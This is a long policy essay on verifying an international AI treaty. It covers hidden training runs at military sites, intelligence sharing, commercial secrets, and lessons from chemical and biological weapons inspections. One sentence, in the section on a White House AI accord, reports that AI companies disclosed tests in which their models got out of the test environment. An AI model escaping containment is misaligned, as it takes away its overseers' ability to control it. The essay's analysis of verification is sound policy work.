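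A violator can choose where to carry out a banned run. If monitoring had an 80% chance of catching a run at an ordinary data centre but a 20% chance at a military one, a government that knew this would use the military centre. Its chance of being caught would then be 20%, however well the treaty monitored other sites. Automated monitoring is not necessarily weaker than visits by people, but the draft would rely on it most at the sites where a failure would be hardest to notice.

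Article VII also covers only the routine monitoring of declared clusters. For challenge inspections, the draft tells inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information, but it doesn't say what a host may cover or what it must show instead. An AI treaty should settle both in advance, because a host and an inspection team can't invent a new kind of proof during a 24-hour wait at the gate. (Governments that refuse access altogether on grounds of national security are a separate problem.)

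The treaty could also let each party keep a small amount of computing entirely secret. At the speed used above, 79 chips would need a year to reach 10^24 operations. That many chips might be enough for a country's most sensitive work, but its armed forces would probably ask for thousands. The allowance would also need a limit on continuing the same run from one year to the next.

### Why better checks can make agreement harder

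Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in War on the Rocks that the demands for assurance and secrecy reinforce each other. A host that worries about what its data could reveal provides less of it, which leaves more doubt about whether the host is complying. Politicians and officials whose support the treaty needs then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose even more. Better AI analysis may catch more violations, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data. A host also has to consider what a rival's future systems might learn from that data. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement less likely.

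His main example is the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Each visit would give it more assurance but also another opportunity to spy.

An invented example shows how much the four extra visits might have mattered. Suppose there are 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors choose which to investigate at random. If one of them is a secret test, inspectors have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven, so even seven visits could not rule out a single test. If ten are secret tests, the chance of finding at least one is about 50% with three visits and 81% with seven.

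Treaty opponents could also exploit uncertainty about how easy it is to cheat. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but Daley explains that the technique's usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a full test ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and then insist that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Opponents of an AI treaty could do the same with every imaginable way of hiding a training run.

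The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground tests, so the superpowers could keep testing underground for decades. The easiest way to settle a similar dispute over AI would be to exempt military data centres, but governments could then lawfully use them for the training that the treaty was meant to stop.

Daley's argument rests on earlier arms control disputes and reasoning about incentives, so it doesn't show that this cycle is inevitable. The cycle continues only if each stricter check exposes more than the last, and a yes-or-no proof or an inspection of cables might avoid that. Daley himself proposes "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from other secrets and letting the host verify what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but says it is still conjecture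 whether this would work against a hostile state.

Governments also have to decide how much doubt they should tolerate, since technology can't settle that for them. According to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), the main obstacles to strong verification in nuclear arms control were political. Negotiators could reduce later arguments by agreeing, before anyone is under suspicion, on how large a hidden run the checks must detect, how reliably and how soon.

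Joint testing would help negotiators choose realistic figures. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators would need to work much faster. The new American-Chinese dialogue on AI might be a place to start, though War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that it has no verification mechanism.

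### The accuser's sources

Intelligence agencies commonly share information under the "third party rule", also called originator control, which bars the receiving agency from passing the information on without the supplying agency's consent. Scher and colleagues note that the rule can apply even to oversight bodies.

Suppose Norway suspects a hidden cluster because of a message that a British agency intercepted. Norway needs British permission to attach the message to a complaint, and Britain may refuse because the text would show the suspect which of its communication lines was insecure. Norway could still give the cluster's location and say that its information is reliable. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires "all appropriate information", which probably allows a state to withhold such a message.

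Even a complaint with no evidence attached can expose a source. If it names one of the forty halls on a base, the suspect can ask who knew about that hall. Norway could make the source harder to identify by requesting an inspection of the whole base, but the inspectors would see far more of the host's lawful secrets.

A complaint that other governments can't examine is only as convincing as the government that makes it. Suppose council members think there is a 2% chance that a building hides an illegal cluster. An accuser then says it has secret proof. One member believes that this accuser would say so in 90% of cases where the building was guilty and 5% of cases where it was innocent. By Bayes' rule, that member should raise its estimate to

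(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

Another member thinks the accuser would make the same claim about half of all innocent buildings, so its estimate rises only to 3.5%. The two members heard the same statement, and their estimates differ almost entirely because one trusts the accuser more. A shipping record or a commercial satellite image would narrow the gap, because both members could study it themselves.

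Under a blocking rule, Norway could start an inspection without persuading most of the council. It could use the British message to choose the site and then rely on what the inspectors found, which everyone could discuss openly. This should work well for an undeclared cluster, since a chip count would replace the intercepted message as evidence. It would work badly at the air force's data centre, where the host's secrecy could keep inspectors from finding their own evidence. The accuser's intelligence would then still be the only evidence, and nobody else could examine it.

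An accuser could also show its intelligence to the technical secretariat in confidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency has received satellite images and documents from governments, including some about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Its staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher and colleagues. The secretariat could then tell the council whether the evidence justified a visit. Members would still rely on someone else's judgement, but many would trust an international official more than the accuser.

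### What Washington and Beijing would receive

The MIRI draft would make such confidential sharing much harder because it requires the technical body to share everything with the United States and China, including intelligence from other governments and inspection results. This requirement, which also endangers whistleblowers, applies even though the draft requires the technical body to protect state secrets and allows inspectors to pass the Executive Council only information relevant to the agreement.

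Britain would presumably not give the technical body an intercepted message about a Chinese data centre, because the technical body would have to send it to Beijing. American and Chinese agencies would have the same reason to withhold what they knew about each other's countries. The technical body would therefore probably receive the least intelligence about the two countries with the most advanced AI. Even a British report about a third country could show China and the United States how Britain collects its information.

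The accused state's secrets would be at risk too. Suppose inspectors visit an Indian military data centre and the technical body stores their notes and recordings. The body's duty to protect secrets suggests keeping unrelated material private, but its duty to share suggests sending everything to Washington and Beijing. The draft's examples of what to share end with "any other information relevant to compliance", which could support limiting the duty to relevant material. But India's defence ministry would probably assume that anything an inspector wrote down might reach China.

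The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host of an inspection some protection for its secrets. The host receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The secretariat removes this information where possible, but has the final say. It keeps the detailed evidence about the suspected violation in a protected appendix. The accusing state's observer could leak secrets, because they may contact their embassy throughout the inspection and hear what the inspectors find, but the host decides how much of the site the observer sees.

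Scher and colleagues want full sharing because they expect both powers to insist on checking compliance for themselves. Both could still do so under a narrower duty, with the technical body sharing its findings and the inspection data behind them but withholding unrelated secrets and any intelligence a government had supplied in confidence. A small panel of experts with security clearances could examine that intelligence and report how strong it was. Daley suggests such a panel for sensitive tests of verification methods.

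The agency that supplied the intelligence would have to consent, and both powers would have to accept that the panel might hold evidence about them that they could not see. They might accept this because each could then submit evidence against the other without revealing its sources to the accused government.

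## Commercial interests and company secrets

The secrets at most sites an AI treaty would cover belong to companies. Companies own most large data centres, keep the logs and employ the people who could explain them, but a treaty binds only states. Inspectors therefore depend on a government that can make a company grant access quickly. The company's lawyers may delay access even when the government wants to clear its name, and a government with something to hide may welcome the delay.

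### What an inspection could expose

Baker and colleagues count model weights, algorithms, training data and user data among the AI industry's most sensitive information. They observe that in past treaties, leaks of trade secrets mattered less politically than leaks that endangered national security. The theft of model weights can be both kinds of leak, since it could give a rival company a product and a rival army a new capability.

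| Secret | What a competitor would gain | How it could leave the site |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model | On a drive or over a network |
| Training methods | A cheaper or better next model | In an inspector's memory |
| Customer data | Other firms' plans, private conversations | In copied records or photographs of screens |
| Chip designs | Help in making or attacking chips | Mostly from the designer or factory, not from a data centre |
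| Number of chips and how busy they are | A view of the company's capacity and plans | In the inspection report |

Searching inspectors for storage devices does a lot to protect the weights, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but it can't stop an inspector from remembering a training method that fits in two sentences. Scher and colleagues assume that computing needs fall threefold each year. At that rate, a method that cuts computing by 30% is worth about four months of ordinary progress (3^(−0.33) ≈ 0.7), which is roughly what a competitor would gain by learning it from an inspector. Four months could matter a great deal in a close race, but the secret loses its value much faster than a chemical recipe that stays profitable for decades.

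Companies also want to hide things that no competitor could use, such as an engineer's warning that a training run would break the limit, or evidence that the company trained a model on pirated books. The chemical weapons organisation's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) lets a state label information confidential but forbids it to use the label to conceal non-compliance. In deciding whether something is confidential, the Director-General must weigh possible damage to a firm and unfair advantage to others against the needs of verification.

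An AI treaty could make this more concrete by asking who would benefit from disclosure. If a competitor could use the information to build a better model, it is a trade secret, and managed access should protect it where possible. If only a regulator, a court or a newspaper would be interested, the company should have to show it to the inspectors. A list of training data may interest all of them. The treaty could forbid governments to use what inspectors find in such records for anything except judging compliance. The company would then have less reason to destroy the list, but authors with a good claim against the company would have to get their evidence some other way.

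### Why the chemical industry accepted inspections

Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, testified in favor of the Chemical Weapons Convention at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on April 15, 1997 (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). FAS's *Industry, business support CWC* quotes him as saying that his members had at first shared many of the critics' worries, especially about proprietary information. They then helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, and put them through "live-fire tests over and over again". The U.S. Department of Commerce also tested its draft declaration forms on companies and revised them after industry comments.

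Webber was arguing for ratification, so his testimony is weak evidence about how well the trial inspections protected secrets. It does show that the companies were willing to accept real inspections after the trials. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes another industry leader who said that senators were always astonished to find that the chemical industry supported the treaty. The main pharmaceutical association also asked the Senate to approve it, according to the Congressional Record.

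The companies also had commercial reasons to support the convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. Samuel Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, warned in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) that staying out would expose American companies to the convention's penalties. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed ratification, suspected that the industry hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. The industry may have had several motives, and it also helped limit the burden the convention would place on it.

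OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what inspectors may collect and report. They may ask only for information they need and may not record irrelevant things they happen to see. Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. A plant can keep its most sensitive plans and photographs locked up on the premises instead of sending them to OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the organisation must give a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state.

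The annex also created a commission to settle disputes over leaks. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions. It first tries mediation. If that fails, it can write a non-binding report. It can impose a settlement only if the dispute is between two states and both have agreed to arbitration. A company can't bring a case itself and has to persuade its government to do so.

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission had no disputes to resolve in its first 19 years (OPCW, 2016). Eight years later, its members were still practising on an invented case, according to *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024). This is an encouraging sign that routine inspections of chemical plants protect company secrets, but governments may have settled complaints quietly or declined to pursue them. Nobody has held a challenge inspection either, which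 would put more secrets at risk.

### Why inspections for biological weapons failed

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors because negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001. Governments had been working since 1995 on a protocol, an additional agreement that would have required declarations and visits. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes (Rebecca Whitehair and Seth Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

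*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) explained why the chemical weapons treaty was a poor model for a biological one. The ingredients of chemical weapons are made in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Governments can declare them all, inspectors can visit them repeatedly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could work on weapons. The United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

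Mahley argued that companies would therefore run a risk for almost no benefit. A factory's total capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment could reveal how it kept costs down. A company that covered up such things might look guilty. Competitors could also make false allegations, which the company could refute only by giving up secrets, probably after its business had already been harmed.

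Commercial secrecy was only one objection. Mahley also said the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and so the most national security information at risk. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) lists the danger to export controls as another objection. Better protection for companies would not have satisfied Mahley, because he thought even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would fail to produce useful, accurate or complete information.

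Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have deadlocked even if the United States had not rejected the protocol. Russia at first wanted investigations to require authorisation by the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, and later proposed excluding evidence from defectors. Iran and several other countries wanted to dismantle export controls on biological equipment. The negotiators worked by consensus, so any of these governments could have blocked an agreement.

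Others thought the draft was worth having. The Acronym Institute reports that some fifty countries had called for finishing the negotiations, though other delegates suspected that some of them were only trying to gain politically before the expected American refusal. Two weeks before the refusal, a former ambassador named Leonard told a congressional hearing that the protocol, though imperfect, would make the United States safer (Mahley, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) called the rejection an error.

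The American government cited drug companies' secrets as an argument against the protocol, but it had other reasons and would probably have rejected the protocol even without this one. Four years earlier, the pharmaceutical association had supported a treaty that allowed inspectors to enter chemical plants, which suggests that companies object to particular terms more than to inspections themselves.

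### Which case AI resembles

International rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The Chemical Weapons Convention covers far more companies. FindLaw reports an estimate that about 3,000 American manufacturers made chemicals in just one of its categories. The chemical industry negotiated inspection rules with governments, and five to ten AI companies could do the same in one room.

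But the number of companies depends on where the treaty sets its limits. Belfield was writing about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. The draft also requires anyone with more than 16 H100s to put them in a declared facility. Universities, hospitals and small firms can afford that many, so the inspectors' list might start out like the chemical industry's but soon look more like Mahley's list of biological laboratories. Algorithmic progress would add to this effect. At the same threefold rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what takes 10^26 now.

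AI companies also have more to lose from a single theft than chemical companies do. Someone who steals a chemical process still has to build a plant, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. A confidentiality annex copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention would probably not satisfy AI companies. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency's duty to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", but their own draft gives all inspection results to the American and Chinese governments. Companies in each country would have to accept that their records might reach the government of their competitors in the other.

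On the other hand, AI companies might want a treaty because it would restrain their rivals. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as one of the most outspoken supporters of slower AI development. Anthropic and its competitors are also among the firms spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. Asking for a slowdown while building faster is not necessarily hypocritical.

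Suppose two companies each earn 4 if both race and 6 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns 1 and its rival earns 8. Whatever the other does, each company earns more by racing, but both earn more if both slow down than if both race. So Amodei could sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to slow down alone.

A sceptic would answer that a common limit favours whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. That company could keep selling its existing model from data centres it has already built, while the treaty stopped competitors from training a better one. A company also risks little by calling for a limit while no government seems likely to impose one.

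The same example suggests a way to test whether the companies are sincere. Under an agreement, a company that secretly races earns 8 if nobody notices and nothing if inspectors catch it. It gains by cheating unless the inspectors catch it more than a quarter of the time, because 0.75 × 8 = 6, which is what it earns by complying. Each company therefore needs good inspections of the other, and it can hardly expect them without accepting the same. A company that mainly wants to hold back its competitors would support inspections in general but resist them at its own sites. Belfield recommends pilot projects to find inspection methods that don't leak information. Companies that want a slowdown could volunteer for these without waiting for a treaty.

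### The White House accord

So far the companies have agreed to check themselves. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which their models got out of the test environment.

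The accord describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models during training and use for risks such as dangerous biology skills or attempts to hack other systems. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the monitoring again, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. The accord, which The Western Journal quotes at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

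On December 3, officials and the companies met to set dates. Each company is to form its team and hire its auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. It "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date too, according to CNA (2026).

If the companies follow through, these checks could reveal things that an inspector on a three-day visit would miss. The internal team knows the code, can watch a training run from beginning to end and can talk to people who would never speak freely to a foreign official. Its records might later help investigators reconstruct what happened. An auditor who reports to board members also gives them a reason to ask questions, because they could no longer claim they hadn't been told.

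But a treaty investigation would have to establish whether a company trained a model above an agreed limit, while the accord's auditor assesses only whether the company's safety controls work. A company could have excellent controls on a forbidden model. The accord would also be no help with a hidden military cluster or a Chinese laboratory.

The auditors may not be very independent either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor or an easy test. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US government reviewer of foreign investments objects that the accord says companies "should" act, where an enforceable agreement would say "shall". The law required the security agreements his committee negotiated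 with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He thinks the accord leaves all of that to others and does nothing to change the companies' commercial incentives.

The December dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't create a penalty for breaking it. Trump calls the accord "morally binding". An AI treaty could strengthen these arrangements by requiring parties to turn them into law. Auditors would have to check compliance with the treaty's limits, keep their records for several years and hand them over in an investigation. Inspectors would still need to verify those records, because the company would have helped produce them.

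### Penalties and compensation for leaks

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can discipline inspectors who give away a company's secrets. If they have already left, it can reprimand them, refuse to employ them again and take away financial entitlements such as provident fund money. In serious cases, the Director-General can lift an inspector's immunity so that a national court can try them.

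A leak from the OPCW shows how hard this is to use. In May 2019, a website published an internal assessment that disagreed with the organisation's findings about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), outside investigators interviewed 29 people over seven months. They concluded that one former inspector had given university professors a USB drive with files in the highest secrecy category, and that another had discussed secret material with staff who had no need to know it. Both men had left the organisation and refused to cooperate. The investigators couldn't establish who had sent the document to the website. The report's remedies were more training, annual declarations by staff and a review of the rules.

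The report suggests that an AI inspectorate would struggle to prove who had leaked a training method, particularly if no file changed hands. However, the report is the organisation's own account of a dispute with two of its critics, and the leak concerned the organisation's evidence rather than a company's technology. The inspectorate should give dissenting inspectors a protected way to present their views to the parties, because strict secrecy rules could otherwise prevent an inspector from speaking up about a finding they thought was wrong.

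Penalties would have to apply to the company that benefits from the theft. If a stolen method saves a competitor $100 million and the victim has a one-in-ten chance of proving the theft, a fine has to exceed $1 billion to make stealing unprofitable, because only one thief in ten would pay it. A large AI company could pay that much, but an inspector could not. The parties would need to put such fines into their own laws, and a government might be reluctant to fine a leading domestic company for stealing from a foreign rival.

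The Chemical Weapons Convention also doesn't guarantee compensation for leaks. Under its confidentiality annex, the organisation that carries out inspections is not liable for leaks by its staff, and the organisation's policy leaves any payment to individual states. An AI treaty could instead set up a fund to compensate companies. If one inspection in 200 leaked a secret worth $100 million, the average cost would be $500,000 per inspection, or $10 million a year for a country that received the MIRI draft's maximum of 20 inspections. The leak rate and the secret's value are invented, but if losses were of roughly this size, the parties could probably afford to insure companies against them.

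Deciding who deserves payment would be harder, because a competitor may have discovered the same method independently. A company could deposit a sealed description of its main secrets before inspectors arrive. That would prove it had the method first, but not that an inspector passed it on. The fund would also have to cap its payments, since no fund could cover the theft of a leading model's weights.

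It would be better to prevent leaks by choosing inspectors carefully. The chemical annex restricts what former staff may say but not whom they may work for. Former AI inspectors should have to wait before joining a competitor of any company they inspected. If a training method is worth about four months of progress, a one-year wait would remove most of its value. The treaty organisation would have to pay them during that year, or few good engineers would accept a job that already pays badly by industry standards. The organisation should also run its own AI models on isolated machines for inspectors to use, because an inspector who pasted a company's code into a rival's chatbot would be sending the code to that rival.

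### Domestic laws that open the door

These protections do not get inspectors into a facility if the company refuses. In the United States, a routine inspection under the convention requires an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge if the facility does not consent. For challenge inspections, the Senate's conditions for ratification required the president to certify that Americans would have constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, according to the Congressional Record.

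Such protections could conflict with an AI treaty's low threshold for inspections. A comparison of costs could justify a visit when the chance of a violation is only 2%, but an American judge who had to find probable cause, the usual standard for a criminal search, would be very unlikely to approve it. The judge might also need several days to decide, while the MIRI draft gives the host only 24 hours to admit the inspectors.

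Governments could solve much of this by getting consent in advance. A company that wanted to run a large data centre or buy advanced chips would first have to agree to inspections, record-keeping and staff interviews. Belfield similarly proposes that domestic regulation allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. The company could also agree with the inspectors beforehand which rooms and records they may see, as chemical plants do in their facility agreements. India's legislation to implement the chemical convention proposed a national authority to negotiate such agreements, coordinate inspections and protect confidential information, according to Indian Kanoon.

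Advance consent would not cover a hidden cluster, because its unlicensed owner would never have given it. Each party therefore needs a judge or official who can authorise entry within hours, and criminal penalties for destroying logs or obstructing entry. Parties should have to pass these laws before the treaty takes effect, so that no government discovers only after an accusation that it lacks the power to act.

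Companies will lobby for exceptions while their parliaments write these laws, and other countries will copy the exceptions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* warned that exclusions the United States had made for itself under the Chemical Weapons Convention would backfire when other governments refused American requests for inspections or stopped samples from leaving the country for analysis. If American law let AI companies withhold their training code from inspectors, China could pass the same law, and American officials would have little basis to complain when a Chinese company used it.

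## How governments protect themselves and their allies

A law that lets a government keep inspectors out matters only if another government requests an inspection. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have accused one another of serious violations for more than two decades, and any of them could have demanded a challenge inspection. According to the OPCW, none had done so between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025. Nor had any party requested the convention's other formal procedure, an investigation of alleged use. FDD's *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* found the same in February 2026. In November 2026 Britain again accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, but it proposed that the OPCW next identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States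 Parties*.

### Accusations without a request

The longest-running American accusations are against Iran. In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and had several thousand tonnes of agent. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) quotes John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, calling challenge inspections a "flexible and indispensable tool" in January 2002, but the United States still did not request one. In a report on 2015, reproduced by Iran Watch, the State Department said it could not certify that Iran had declared all its production facilities, had transferred no chemical weapons and kept no secret stockpile. In November 2018 the American ambassador told an OPCW meeting that Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs, according to The Algemeiner's *US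 Ambassador* (2018).

The accusations later shifted to weapons based on medical drugs such as anaesthetics. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine*, Shampaine (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council that the United States had raised this concern since 2018 and had sanctioned an Iranian organisation, the Shahid Meisami Group. She did not mention an inspection. A few weeks before her statement, Israel had bombed the group's research complex. Israel could not have requested an inspection because it has signed the convention but never ratified it. According to FDD, Israel has not ratified it partly because challenge inspections might reach its nuclear facilities.

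On April 7, 2018, a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, firing 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research centre. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* argues that they should have sent inspectors instead. The three governments had enough information to target the sites, so they could have named them in an inspection request.

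The OPCW had already inspected Barzah twice and seen no violations. But Syria received notice of the first inspection on January 19, 2017, postponed it because of "security concerns", and let the team in on February 25. That gave it five weeks to move anything incriminating, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have happened sooner, with the exits monitored and an American observer present. But it would not have punished the government for Douma, which was one purpose of the missile strike.

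The three governments also had an easier option. In September 2013 the Executive Council had told the technical secretariat to inspect any site that a party linked to Syria's weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. Trapp points out that the Council could not stop such an inspection and that nobody ever requested one. The Council's voting rule therefore can't be the main reason governments hold back from requesting inspections.

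### Why nobody has asked

Fear of retaliation is a common explanation for the lack of requests. If the United States demanded to inspect an Iranian laboratory, Iran could demand to inspect an American one. The article on Syria proposes that several governments make a request together so that none is singled out, and predicts that the Council would reject a baseless counter-request. That prediction seems optimistic, because blocking a request takes so many votes. Fear of a counter-inspection also doesn't explain why countries with few military secrets have never made a request. They may instead fear losing trade or aid.

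Tucker records that British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites also concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. If they were right, a counter-inspection would be unpleasant but bearable for a government that was keeping the rules, and much worse for one that was breaking them.

Accusers may also want to protect their intelligence sources. Jonathan Tucker, an American arms control specialist, suspected that this was why Washington did not follow up its allegations against Iran in 2000. It is a weaker explanation for later years, when the United States publicly named the Shahid Meisami Group and cited leaked Iranian documents. It hardly fits Syria, where victims had posted thousands of videos of attacks and the three governments revealed which sites they suspected when they bombed them.

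Finding nothing is a more serious risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials are 70% sure a site is guilty, and inspectors would find the evidence at half of all guilty sites. After a clean inspection, the officials should still put the probability of guilt at

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 54%.

However, the suspect would announce that inspectors had cleared it. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that if the OPCW went into Syria and found nothing, Russia would use this to discredit the organisation. Barzah was already a risky choice because two inspections there had found nothing. In Iran, a small laboratory that turned anaesthetics into weapons might look much like one doing medical research. A government that has repeated an accusation for 25 years also has more to lose from a clean report than one making it for the first time.

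A powerful ally can protect a government suspected of a violation. Russia sent forces to support the Syrian government and embedded officers in the Syrian army, so inspectors might have had to work among Russian soldiers. Russia could also veto any response by the UN Security Council. A government considering an accusation might reasonably doubt that it would gain anything by proving a violation that nobody would punish.

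The suspected state might also refuse the inspection. FDD lists this alongside retaliation as a main reason why governments have not used challenge inspections. It suggests that they were reluctant to authorise a mission to Russia because Moscow would almost certainly have blocked it and shown how little the OPCW could do. Trapp describes a similar fear that a failed inspection in Syria might have damaged the procedure itself.

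Finally, governments had other ways to establish facts. The OPCW has sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain as well as Syria. After the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm which nerve agent the attackers had used. Britain hinted that Russia had an undeclared weapons programme but never pursued this formally. In Ukraine, OPCW teams confirmed on three visits that a riot control agent was present on the battlefield, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The least demanding option is to let the accused government investigate itself. In July 2025 Shampaine welcomed a Sudanese committee set up to examine an American finding that Sudan had used chemical weapons. Sixteen months later, Britain was still asking Sudan to complete a credible investigation.

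These routes probably explain most of the cases in which somebody used a chemical weapon. An attack leaves evidence where the victims are, and a victim's government can invite inspectors without asking the attacker. The evidence of a secret stockpile or laboratory is in the suspect's territory. In Iran's case there was no comparable substitute, and the most likely reasons for doing nothing are that Iran might have refused or inspectors might have found nothing.

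The reluctance may also reinforce itself. Tucker expected the first challenge inspection to set the tone for all later ones, which makes every government want another to go first. He also thought that the longer the right went unused, the more proof people would expect from the first government to use it.

### Could an unused right still deter?

If a government gives up a plan for a secret plant because inspectors might come, the decision leaves no record. So the absence of challenge inspections could mean either that the right to request them deters violations or that nobody takes it seriously.

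If the threat of a challenge inspection deters violations, serious suspicions should be rare and governments should prepare for a visit. If nobody takes the threat seriously, suspicions should pile up without anyone requesting an inspection. The accusations against Iran, Russia, Sudan and Syria look more like the second case. The evidence on preparation is mixed. By 2002 at least eight countries, including India, Pakistan, Britain and the United States, had held trial challenge inspections, which suggests that they thought a real one was possible. But in May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 parties had not told the OPCW where inspection teams should enter the country, and 107 had provided no record of which radio frequencies the teams could use, though some of these countries may just have disorganised ministries.

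The best evidence on whether challenge inspections deter cheating would come from inside a government that cheated, and some of it may now be available. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government gave the OPCW more than 100,000 documents about the country's old chemical weapons programme, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. If they show that officials moved weapons or cancelled projects because they feared a challenge inspection, the right to request one had some effect even in Syria. If the documents never mention that fear, that would suggest the right was a weak deterrent.

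The right clearly did not deter Assad enough. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed that Syrian teams had found dozens of munitions that Assad had hidden. Syria is an unusual test, however, because it joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. The right may have had more effect on governments that joined willingly, but they also had less reason to cheat.

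### Four ways to obstruct an investigation

North Korea is the clearest example of a government refusing an inspection. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples that did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. American satellite images then suggested that it was hiding nuclear waste at two undeclared sites. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites, kept the inspectors out and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

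FDD explains that a state can't legally refuse a special inspection. When North Korea refused one, the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider. In 1994 the United States made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and could put off the disputed inspections for years. The deal collapsed before they took place, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The refusal kept the inspectors out permanently, although it also drew attention to the problem and led to an eight-year freeze.

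A government can also pass a law in advance that allows it to refuse inspections. Section 307 of the 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention allows managed access but doesn't let a state refuse an inspection. If a president used section 307, the refusal would be legal under American law but would break the treaty, since a state can't use its own laws to excuse a breach of international law.

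No president has had to use this law to refuse a challenge inspection. But it shows other governments that a request might fail, and it gives them a precedent if they want a similar law. American negotiators would probably ask for a similar exception in an AI treaty, and it would be unrealistic to expect Chinese negotiators to go without one.

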